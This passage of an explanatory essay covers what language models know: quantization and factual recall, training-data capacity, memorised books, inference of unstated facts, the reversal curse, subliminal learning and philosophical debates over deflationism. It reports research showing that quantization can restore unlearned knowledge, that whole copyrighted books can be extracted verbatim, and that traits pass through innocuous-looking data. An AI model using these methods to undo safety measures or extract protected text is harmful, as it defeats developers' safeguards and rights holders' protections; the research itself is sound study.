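N is the number of bits, and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values that the file can store. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.125, and weights of 0.30 and 0.28 both become 0.25. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.008, and the same two weights become roughly 0.297 and 0.281, so they remain distinct.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested what this does to factual recall. They asked three models 9,696 questions about single facts, such as a country's capital or the name of a person's mother. With a common quantization tool called BitsAndBytes, the models gave these shares of correct answers:

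| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 72.2% |

The models lost almost nothing at 8 bits and between 2.5 and 5.4 points at 4 bits. The losses tended to be larger where the original model was already weak. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B still got every capital city right, but its score on questions about people's mothers fell from 39% to 32%.

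In one very different result, Wang and colleagues used another method, GPTQ, to store Qwen2.5-14B in 4 bits, and its score fell from 73% to 25%. Its accuracy at naming people's mothers fell from 59% to 1%. Yet on a second test, with questions that combine two facts (such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is), the same 4-bit model scored 23.3%, against 24.7% for the original. If rounding had erased two thirds of the model's facts, this second score would probably have fallen much more. Many of the facts were probably still in the weights, and something about the first test kept the model from giving them.

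Quantization sometimes seemed to improve recall. The original Llama3-8B answered 4.5% of the two-fact questions correctly, but two of its quantized versions answered about 20% correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise from rounding can occasionally help recall. But both improved versions came from the same outside uploader, and the two BitsAndBytes versions dropped to about 3%, so the uploader's files may have differed from the original in some other way.

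Quantization has a larger effect than the ordinary noise between servers. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably tell a 4-bit version of a model from the original after about 300 tokens of output. The two versions share the same code and training and give mostly the same answers, but their weights differ, so they are different implementations on the widest reading of the word.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that lower precision can also bring back answers that unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove particular knowledge, seemed to have removed. *QUAIL* explains this with the rounding formula. Unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, for example from 0.30 to 0.28, and 4-bit storage then rounds the old and new values to the same number. Some newer methods are less affected. *KUDA* (2026) reports that the effect of its unlearning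 method survives both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, although the 4-bit models got somewhat worse at other tasks. When the answers do come back, they must come from something the unlearned model's weights still held, because rounding adds no information about the removed subject.

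## Can we tell what a model knows from the data it was trained on?

The second reading of "implementation" includes the training data and procedure as well as the code. It looks far more promising than the code alone, because a model gets its facts from the data. Someone with all three could train the model and question it, but then they would be studying the trained model rather than predicting what it knows.

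### What a training corpus contains

A training corpus is the text a model learns from. Most of it usually comes from web pages, and developers add encyclopedias, computer code, scientific papers and books. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. Reading that much text day and night at 250 words a minute would take about 85,000 years, so even the people who assemble a corpus know most of it only through samples and statistics.

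Outsiders often can't tell what a model knows from its training data because they can't see the data. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their training data, and other developers publish a model's weights but not its data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that spread through file sharing. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, but the developers of DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had not disclosed whether they used it. The researchers found that these three models could reproduce distinctive passages from some of the same books, and concluded that all three had been trained on at least parts of those books.

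The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the training data and the weights of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that traces a model's output back to its training data, which contains trillions of tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits an answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, looks for the longest stretch that appears word for word in the training data. It searches quickly by using an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. It then trims matches that would break a word and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the tool found stretches such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

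OLMoTrace can show that a phrase was in the training data, but it misses text that says the same thing in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to find the source of longer pieces of code after someone renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, since many phrases are common enough for a model to produce without having stored them.

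### How much can a model store?

If a model were a compressed copy of its corpus, anyone with the corpus could tell what the model contains. Researchers have measured how much information a model can store, which shows whether a copy would fit.

Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no grammar or facts that could help a model guess, so it can only predict them better than chance by storing something about them. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 options takes 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits of information. For N strings of S tokens and a vocabulary of V, the calculation is:

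```
information in the data = N × S × log₂ V
bits still needed = −Σ log₂ p(correct token)
memorised = information in the data − bits still needed
```

An untrained model has memorised nothing. It gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so each token takes 11 bits to encode. If training raises the probability of each correct token to 1/2, encoding it takes only 1 bit, and the model has memorised the other 10. The researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of strings until the memorised total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits went unused.

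For the model with 8 billion weights, this gives:

```
8 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 GB
15 trillion tokens × about 4 bytes = 60 TB
```

The corpus is more than 16,000 times as large as the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the corpus at only about 7 TB, which is less than 4 bits per token and would take heavy compression, but even 7 TB is nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. The model has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens of training text, so it can't have kept most of the text word for word.

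The capacity experiments used models with at most 20 million weights, so applying the result to a model with 8 billion is an extrapolation. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because at 16 bits per weight the model's whole file is 16 GB, and a file can't hold more information than its size.

### Why estimates of capacity differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found a lower figure, about 2 bits per weight, in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models on short biographies that stated these facts in varying sentences. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, which take about 16 bits to tell apart, and 200 possible birth cities, which take about 8. The place of work added no information because it followed from the employer. Besides the person's name,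 each biography contains about 47 bits of facts, however many words it uses.

Allen-Zhu and Li counted only these facts, while Morris and colleagues counted anything that helped a model predict its strings. A model that learns biographies probably also uses some of its capacity for the sentences around the facts. Their lower figure therefore doesn't contradict the higher one, and it may be closer to what people mean by knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that a model can use the stored facts to answer questions, such as when a given person was born, rather than only repeat the text word for word.

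Their figure also depends on repetition. A model stored 2 bits per weight only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. The corpus is therefore a good guide to whether a model has learned a common fact. Allen-Zhu and Li think the capital of the United States might appear a million times in one pass through a large web crawl, so it is easy to predict that a model trained on that crawl will learn it. It is much harder to predict what the model will learn about a town that appears 40 times.

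Whether a model learns a fact also depends on the rest of its training data. When seven out of eight training tokens were useless text, models stored about 20 times less of the useful material, even though they still saw each useful fact 100 times. When the useful texts began with a marker, much like "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph, models stored only 2 times less. So one model may learn a fact that another doesn't, even if both saw it equally often, because of what else was in the data or how the developers labelled it.

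Recent work suggests that both figures may be too low. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) tuned the training settings far more carefully and trained tiny models on each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed to memorise every fact grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, whereas earlier studies had found that model size had to grow in proportion to that number. However, their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, each with two input tokens and one output token. They also left the token table, which grew with the dataset, out of their count of weights. It isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to a large model trained on each web page once or a few times.

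Estimates of how large a model must be to memorise real reference works differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion weights. Basareh and colleagues think that estimate is too high because the models it was based on stopped training while they were still improving.

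When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, the models had to rely on patterns that many passages share, and they got better at predicting text that wasn't in their training data. We can't tell from the corpus which passages a model at capacity has memorised, and we may not be able to tell from the trained model either. Morris and colleagues predict that a standard test of whether an average passage was in a model's training data does no better than guessing when the model was trained on more than about 100 tokens per weight. The 8-billion-weight model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

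### Whole books, word for word

There are large exceptions to these averages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues took 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that a model would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the continuation as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. This is a strict test, because a model only reaches 0.1% if it gives the 50 correct tokens an average probability of about 87%. They repeated the test every ten characters through the whole book.

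Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table shows, for three models, the share of two other books that passed a stricter threshold of 1%. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
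| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Someone with the corpus could have guessed that models would memorise more of *Harry Potter* than of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) also found in *Memorization* that more text could be extracted from popular books, probably because those books appear in the data many times. But the corpus wouldn't have shown that Llama 3.1 70B would memorise most of *Harry Potter* while Pythia memorised almost none of it. Pythia is much smaller, which explains part of the difference. Size doesn't explain the results for *The Alchemist*, where the figure at the 0.1% threshold was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The full training recipes might explain more, but the researchers say that the reasons a model memorises some texts and not others "are not fully understood".

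They also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out almost the entire *Harry Potter* book from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program always looked for the most likely continuation, and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that four commercial models also each produced thousands of words of the same book nearly verbatim.

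A model can also produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it. In a follow-up, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that would make Llama 2 13B produce the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They succeeded, but the same method also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. Finding a prompt that produces Gretzky's line therefore doesn't show that the model had memorised it.

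Comparing passages from the training data with similar ones the model could not have seen helps separate memory from lucky guesses. This was possible for Wikipedia because the OLMo corpus is public. When OLMo 2 32B was given part of an article, its next 10 tokens matched the original for 7.5% of the articles in its training data, but the comparison with newer articles suggested that lucky guesses could account for about a quarter of those matches. With 50 tokens, it matched 0.74% of the old articles and 0.04% of the new ones. Long matches are therefore much better evidence of memory, but word-for-word memory of this length was rare.

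The same comparison found text that a model has stored but will practically never write. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The model gave many of these passages tiny probabilities, but higher ones than it gave any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. At the low end, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. More than half of the book is therefore hidden knowledge in the sense defined earlier, at least for people who only prompt the model this way and read its output.

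### Facts that no document states

Models can also learn facts that are not stated anywhere in their training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One sentence might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No document said that City 50337 was Paris, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the models could not identify it from a nearby city. Yet when asked to name the hidden cities, the trained models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also pick out a typical food, which required working out the country first.

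In another task, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with reasonable confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they assigned to each answer revealed which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases. Other models learned simple functions, such as x + 14, from pairs of inputs and outputs and could then write out the formula. The models had to do all this without writing out any reasoning.

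The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which did worse than the trained models. This suggests that the trained models had worked out the answers during training rather than recalling the examples when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) lists a related result, in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour, although no training example described it.

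The data did contain the answer, since anyone with the distances and a map could have worked out that City 50337 was Paris. But they would have needed to know which of trillions of tokens to combine, and searching the data for the fact itself would have found nothing. The effect was also unreliable. The models struggled with more complicated functions, and the researchers built special datasets in which all the evidence concerned a handful of hidden facts. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to make dangerous inferences this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so that judgment may be less reassuring for newer models.

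### Facts that the data states but the model can't use

A model can also fail to recall a fact that its training data states plainly. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In their test, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", always with the name first. The models then failed to name the director when given the film. For a second group of celebrities, whose descriptions always came before their names, the models failed in the other direction.

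The training rule makes this less surprising. Each update raises the probability of the next token given the ones before it, so this sentence trains the model to write the title after the name, but not the name after the title. The toy model of France and Italy has the same limitation. Training it on France and Paris changes the row for France, but there is no row for Paris, so the model can't predict which country Paris is in. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the problem partly to the training objective.

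Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and many may only ever appear in one order. When they trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, the models did far better on reversed questions. Models can sometimes reverse what they learned without special training. In *Connecting the Dots*, models that had only seen a function's outputs follow its inputs could work back from an output to the input. The researchers suspect this worked because the models already knew how to invert simple functions.

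Whether a transformer can use a fact in both directions depends on how often each order appears in the data and how the developers trained it, so the reversal curse isn't a fixed property of transformers. Someone who knew all the data and the training method could make a reasonable guess about a particular fact, but finding the sentence in the corpus isn't enough. A model that can't name the director of a film may still name the film when given the director, so failing a question in one direction doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

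### Traits from meaningless numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and the researchers throw out any reply that contains anything else. They train a second model, the student, on these numbers without showing it the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

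The experiment matters to anyone who hopes to predict a model from its data, even though a preference for cats isn't a fact about the world. A person could read every training example and find only numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, an earlier study traced the effect to the tokens where the teacher and student would have predicted different digits. Finding these tokens requires both models, so nobody could pick them out by reading the lists.

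Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. The open models in these experiments were trained with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small set of numbers to add to them. In one series of tests, a Qwen student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training with the best LoRA setting, it named wolves 50.4% of the time with Qwen's standard opening instruction, but only 12.9% of the time when tested without it. The effect faded if the set of added numbers was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

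This makes subliminal learning a poor explanation for most of what ordinary models know. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's online service. OpenAI doesn't say how that service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies. Even in the open models, the same kind of data produced a strong preference or none, depending on a technical setting unrelated to animals.

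### What missing data can show

Missing data is a better guide to what a model doesn't know. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran their test on Llama models with books published after training ended. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came anywhere near the threshold. Someone who knew only when the training data ended could have predicted this result.

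Developers can use this deliberately by removing a dangerous subject from the corpus before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into models with public weights. This matters because anyone can download these models and train them further. The result is also the best evidence for the second reading, because it means that a developer who controls the data can predict at least some of what a model won't know. Removing knowledge after training is harder, as the answers that came back after quantization suggest.

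But filtering works only if it finds all the relevant text. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and when Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce almost nothing except a few famous passages that the book quotes, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Those passages were probably elsewhere in its training data. A developer who removes a textbook on a subject may likewise leave its main points in thousands of forum posts and lecture notes.

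Indirect evidence is even harder to remove. *Connecting the Dots* begins with the worry that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact but leave enough hints in ordinary laboratory protocols for a model to work it out. Its experiments show that this is possible when the facts are simple and the evidence is concentrated, but they don't show that it happens with a real corpus. Filtering the training data also has no effect on what users type. If someone pastes a deleted article into the prompt, attention can carry its contents into the answer, even though the weights hold nothing about it.

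## Does "it is only matrix multiplication" rule out knowledge?

Some people deny that language models have hidden knowledge because they think a model only multiplies matrices and so knows nothing at all. This objection differs from the claim that anyone can predict what a model knows from its code, chips or training data. If it is right, language models have no hidden knowledge, whether or not premise 2 is true.

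*Deflationism* is philosophers' name for the view that language models have no knowledge, beliefs or other mental states. Some deflationists have serious arguments. The appeal to matrix multiplication is weaker than those, but it resembles an argument that philosophers have discussed for three hundred years.

### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive. If it were enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk around inside it like a mill, he argues, the visitor would find only parts pushing against other parts, and nothing that explained a perception. He concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, something without parts, and not to a machine.

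The patient person who works through microgpt with a pocket calculator is in much the same position as this visitor, and would see only one calculation after another. But microgpt's weights capture the fact that "q" and "u" tend to go together. No single multiplication shows this, so examining the calculations one at a time is a poor way to find out what the model as a whole contains.

Leibniz also assumes from the start that the machine thinks, so the visitor's failure to find a thought can't show that there isn't one. His argument needs another premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* finds in his other writings, where he says that a perception represents many things in a single, indivisible subject. In his view, matter is always divisible, so no arrangement of it can be such a subject. Not everyone reads him this way. Duncan, in *Leibniz's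 Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, writes that it is unclear how the argument works, and Lodge (2014) reviews three earlier interpretations and adds a fourth.

If the argument depends on indivisibility, it applies to brains as well as machines. Leibniz accepted this because he thought perception belonged to soul-like substances, not to the body. Most people who dismiss language models as matrix multiplication believe that brains can know things, so they need a reason to treat brains differently.

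### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle offered such a reason in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. But Searle understands no Chinese, and a computer following the same rules would have nothing he lacks. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his view, brains understand because of their biological powers, and a computer that merely runs the right program doesn't have those powers.

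The best-known objection is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Some critics answer that his head would then contain an understanding of Chinese that he couldn't access. Philosophers still disagree about this.

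When a language model runs, the chip carries out the instructions, as Searle does in the Chinese room. The same GPU can run either version of the France and Italy model, and nobody thinks the GPU knows anything about either country. But this doesn't settle whether a model running on the GPU could know something. To rule that out, we would have to accept Searle's general claim that no program is enough for understanding, which would apply equally to a program that manipulated words and logical rules instead of matrices.

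### What does "just" add?

Recent versions of the argument are usually shorter. Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote two of them in *Going Whole Hog*. The writer Cal Newport attributed ChatGPT's brilliance to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Newport introduces one of his conclusions with "Now that we understand how these feats are actually performed", which is close to premise 1.

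Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill consists of dyed linen and cotton fibres, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. They take the opposite extreme from deflationism and argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, but their objection to "just" doesn't depend on that view.

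A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply with a dilemma. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. But a sceptic can avoid this dilemma by describing what needs explaining neutrally, as the text that appears on the screen, and then arguing that we can explain that text without mentioning understanding. That argument may still fail, but it doesn't assume that the model lacks understanding.

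Millière and Buckner's "redescription fallacy" is a similar idea, and it applies to matrix multiplication as well as next-token prediction. In the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they compare the fallacy to arguing that a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They accept that such an argument would be valid if it came with evidence that that kind of system can't have the ability in question. So a deflationist can avoid the fallacy by showing what matrix multiplication can't do.

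In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call this way of arguing "Justaism", a name they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. One of the two versions they describe is that a language model is just a next-token predictor. They compare this to calling humans "next-child producers" because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple objective can produce a complicated system, although they admit that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text.

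The other version is that a language model is just a machine. This argument is valid if thinking is defined as something only humans do, but that definition makes the question uninteresting. Hussain and colleagues point out that the same definition would have stopped biologists from studying thought in animals. They exempt Searle from the charge of Justaism because he says what he thinks programs lack. They don't claim to have shown that language models think.

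### Four debunking arguments

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sorts arguments like these by whether they are based on how people trained the model or on how the model works. It also sorts them by whether they conclude that a mental explanation is unnecessary (*superfluity*) or impossible (*exclusion*). The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Superfluity: we don't need a mental explanation | Exclusion: a mental explanation can't be right |
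|---|---|---|
| Training | A model describes feelings because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. | A model can't understand language because it never had to work out what a speaker meant. |
| Mechanism | A model's statements are successful token predictions, so we needn't suppose that it believes them. | A model can't feel pain because it only multiplies matrices, and pain requires a body. |

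"It is only matrix multiplication" could be either kind of mechanism argument. Most people who say it seem to be making a superfluity argument, that the multiplications already explain the answers and so there is nothing left for knowledge to explain.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that a superfluity argument must meet two conditions. The low-level explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better explanation.

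### Do the two explanations compete?

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining. A neuroscientist could in principle explain the same movement by tracing signals from her eyes through her brain to the muscles of her arm. Most people would accept both explanations. If the neural explanation doesn't rule out her having beliefs, it is hard to see why explaining a model's output by matrix multiplication would rule out the model having them.

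Some philosophers think that physical explanations and explanations by belief compete in humans. If neurons are enough to move a person's arm, it isn't obvious what the person's belief contributes. Paul Churchland went further and argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires belong to a false theory of how people work. A deflationist can agree with Churchland, but must then accept that people don't have beliefs either. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in language models but not in humans.

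The neuroscientist David Marr gave a clear account of how several explanations of one system can be true at once. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. A pocket calculator that has just been asked for 7 + 5 shows how they differ:

| Level | Question | Answer for the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it work out, and why? | The sum of two numbers, because the user wants the total |
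| Algorithmic | How does it represent the numbers, and what steps does it follow? | It writes them in binary and adds them column by column, carrying where necessary |
| Hardware | What physically carries out the steps? | Transistors that switch on and off |

In binary, 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. Adding the columns from right to left gives 1100, which is 12. Another calculator might store each decimal digit separately and follow different steps, and an abacus has no transistors, but all three can add. Each level also explains different things. The calculator shows 12 because it adds, it may reject a nine-digit number because it can store only eight digits, and it goes blank when the battery runs out. The calculator only switches transistors, but that doesn't mean it can't add.

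"Matrix multiplication" doesn't fit neatly into Marr's scheme. It says more than a list of transistors would, but it doesn't tell us which algorithm a model follows. The compiled transformer that counts letters and the one that sorts numbers both multiply matrices, and only one of them can sort. The description is also incomplete. Between its two multiplications, the feed-forward layer sets negative numbers to zero. Without that step, the two grids would be equivalent to a single one:

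```
W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x
```

With it, the layer can treat some inputs differently from others in ways that no single grid could.

Next-token prediction doesn't obviously rule out knowledge either. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues use these examples to argue that next-token prediction is a very general description of many different tasks. A model might learn to reason in order to do some of them well, or it might find a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the training objective alone.

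### Is the low-level explanation better?

If the explanations do compete, the deflationist can argue that the low-level one is simpler, because it involves only calculations, not knowledge or beliefs. But simplicity decides the matter only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that they aren't, because we can use matrix multiplication to explain any output after the fact but not to predict it.

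They are right about the phrase "matrix multiplication" but not about the full calculation. Someone with all the weights can work out the probability of every possible next token for any prompt, apart from small rounding differences. Describing what the model believes would never give such exact predictions.

However, each of these calculations covers only one prompt. Someone who simulated every transistor in the pocket calculator would find that 7 + 5 gives 12, but would have to start again for 7 + 6. The description "it adds" covers both, along with every other sum that fits on the display. Similarly, Millière and Buckner (2024) say in the second part of their *Philosophical Introduction* that a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular situation.

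A mental explanation can be useful, as "it adds" is, but it can also be wrong. In a common test of whether children understand other people's beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves it to a box. Children who understand that Sally has a false belief expect her to look in the basket. According to Millière and Buckner, Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such tasks. If it could reason about other people's beliefs, it should also have handled small changes to the story. Ullman made such changes the same year, and performance dropped sharply.

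That result counts against the mental explanation, at least for the models of the time. But nobody could have predicted it from the fact that the models multiply matrices, because a model that could handle the changes would multiply matrices too.

### When training does explain the answer away

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept one superfluity argument. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe pain, joy and boredom. A model that predicts such text well will produce similar descriptions, whether or not it feels anything. They think this is plausibly a complete explanation of a model's reports of experience, and that it does compete with the explanation that the model really has experiences. A chatbot's claim to be lonely is therefore weak evidence that it is, but this doesn't show that the chatbot feels nothing.

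Learning from what other people have written is a normal way to gain knowledge. Most people learned the capital of France from other people or from books, and they still know it. A model that gives Paris as the capital also learned to do so from human text, so learning this from text doesn't rule out knowledge. Knowledge differs in this way from pain, because someone who has read a hundred descriptions of toothache may be able to describe it convincingly without ever having had one, while someone who has read a hundred accurate descriptions of France and remembers them knows a good deal about France.

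We can also check a model's answer about France against a map and test whether it still gets the answer right when we change the wording, but we have no comparable way to check a report of loneliness.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

According to exclusion arguments, a language model's text, however good it looks, lacks the history or the connections to the world that would give it meaning for the model. Similarly, a copy of a hundred-dollar bill with exactly the same fibres and ink as a real one isn't money, because the wrong people printed it.

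The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument of this kind in 2020. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects those marks to what a speaker wants to communicate, usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it gets, because it has no access to what speakers want to communicate.

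To illustrate this, they imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It does well with small talk. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to build a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful answer.

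A modern chatbot would probably give sensible advice about the bear, but this doesn't refute the argument, because its training text contains plenty of advice about bears and the octopus had never come across any. Bender and Koller argue that without such text, the octopus would have to understand the situation, which it hasn't learned to do from the messages.

Their other example, which avoids questions about what an octopus could work out, is a model that learns from all public Java programs but never sees what any of them does when it runs. It may learn to write code that looks right, but they argue that we couldn't expect it to say what a program will output, because the text doesn't connect the commands to their effects. They discuss the objection that public code often includes tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. They reply that a system equipped to recognise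 and interpret these tests would be learning from more than form.

Bender and three co-authors extended the argument in 2021, in the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". They wrote that a model doesn't intend to communicate anything, and that its text doesn't draw on any picture of the world or of the reader's thoughts, because nothing in its training involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They added that the text still seems meaningful because readers automatically imagine a writer who is trying to tell them something, and so supply the intention that the model lacks.

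This argument is much better than "it is only matrix multiplication" because it specifies what is missing and why training doesn't provide it. It also wouldn't apply to a brain, because people learn language by dealing with each other and the world.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that deflationists haven't shown that models fail to represent what people think and want. Representing this could help a model predict what people write, and post-training rewards it for replies that people like. The researchers also argue that deflationists haven't shown that understanding requires a particular kind of history, and cognitive scientists don't agree about what it requires.

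The first reply is stronger because researchers can test it by looking inside trained models. There is already some evidence that models can learn more from text than it states. In *Connecting the Dots*, models inferred that an unnamed city was Paris from its distances to other cities. Bender and Koller could answer that the models had only connected one name to other names. But a person who has never been to Paris also knows about it mostly through descriptions, so Bender and Koller would need to explain why her experience of other places makes such a difference.

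Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Many current models also learn from images, and some receive rewards in training when their code runs correctly. Bender and Koller accept that data connecting language to something outside it could, in principle, teach a system meaning. So their argument doesn't show that matrix multiplication itself prevents a system from learning meaning.

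### Where should the reduction stop?

People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" rarely go further and call it "just a number cruncher". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why not, because the program handles only numbers and someone could insist that it has nothing to do with words.

Their answer depends on what people designed and improved the system to do. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so it became one. WD-40 was designed to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that its makers have changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better, so by this standard it is still a water displacer.

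Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting tokens, so calling the model a "number cruncher" leaves out what the numbers are for. Post-training adjusts the weights again to make the model better at answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning, a chatbot is a question answerer as well as a token predictor.

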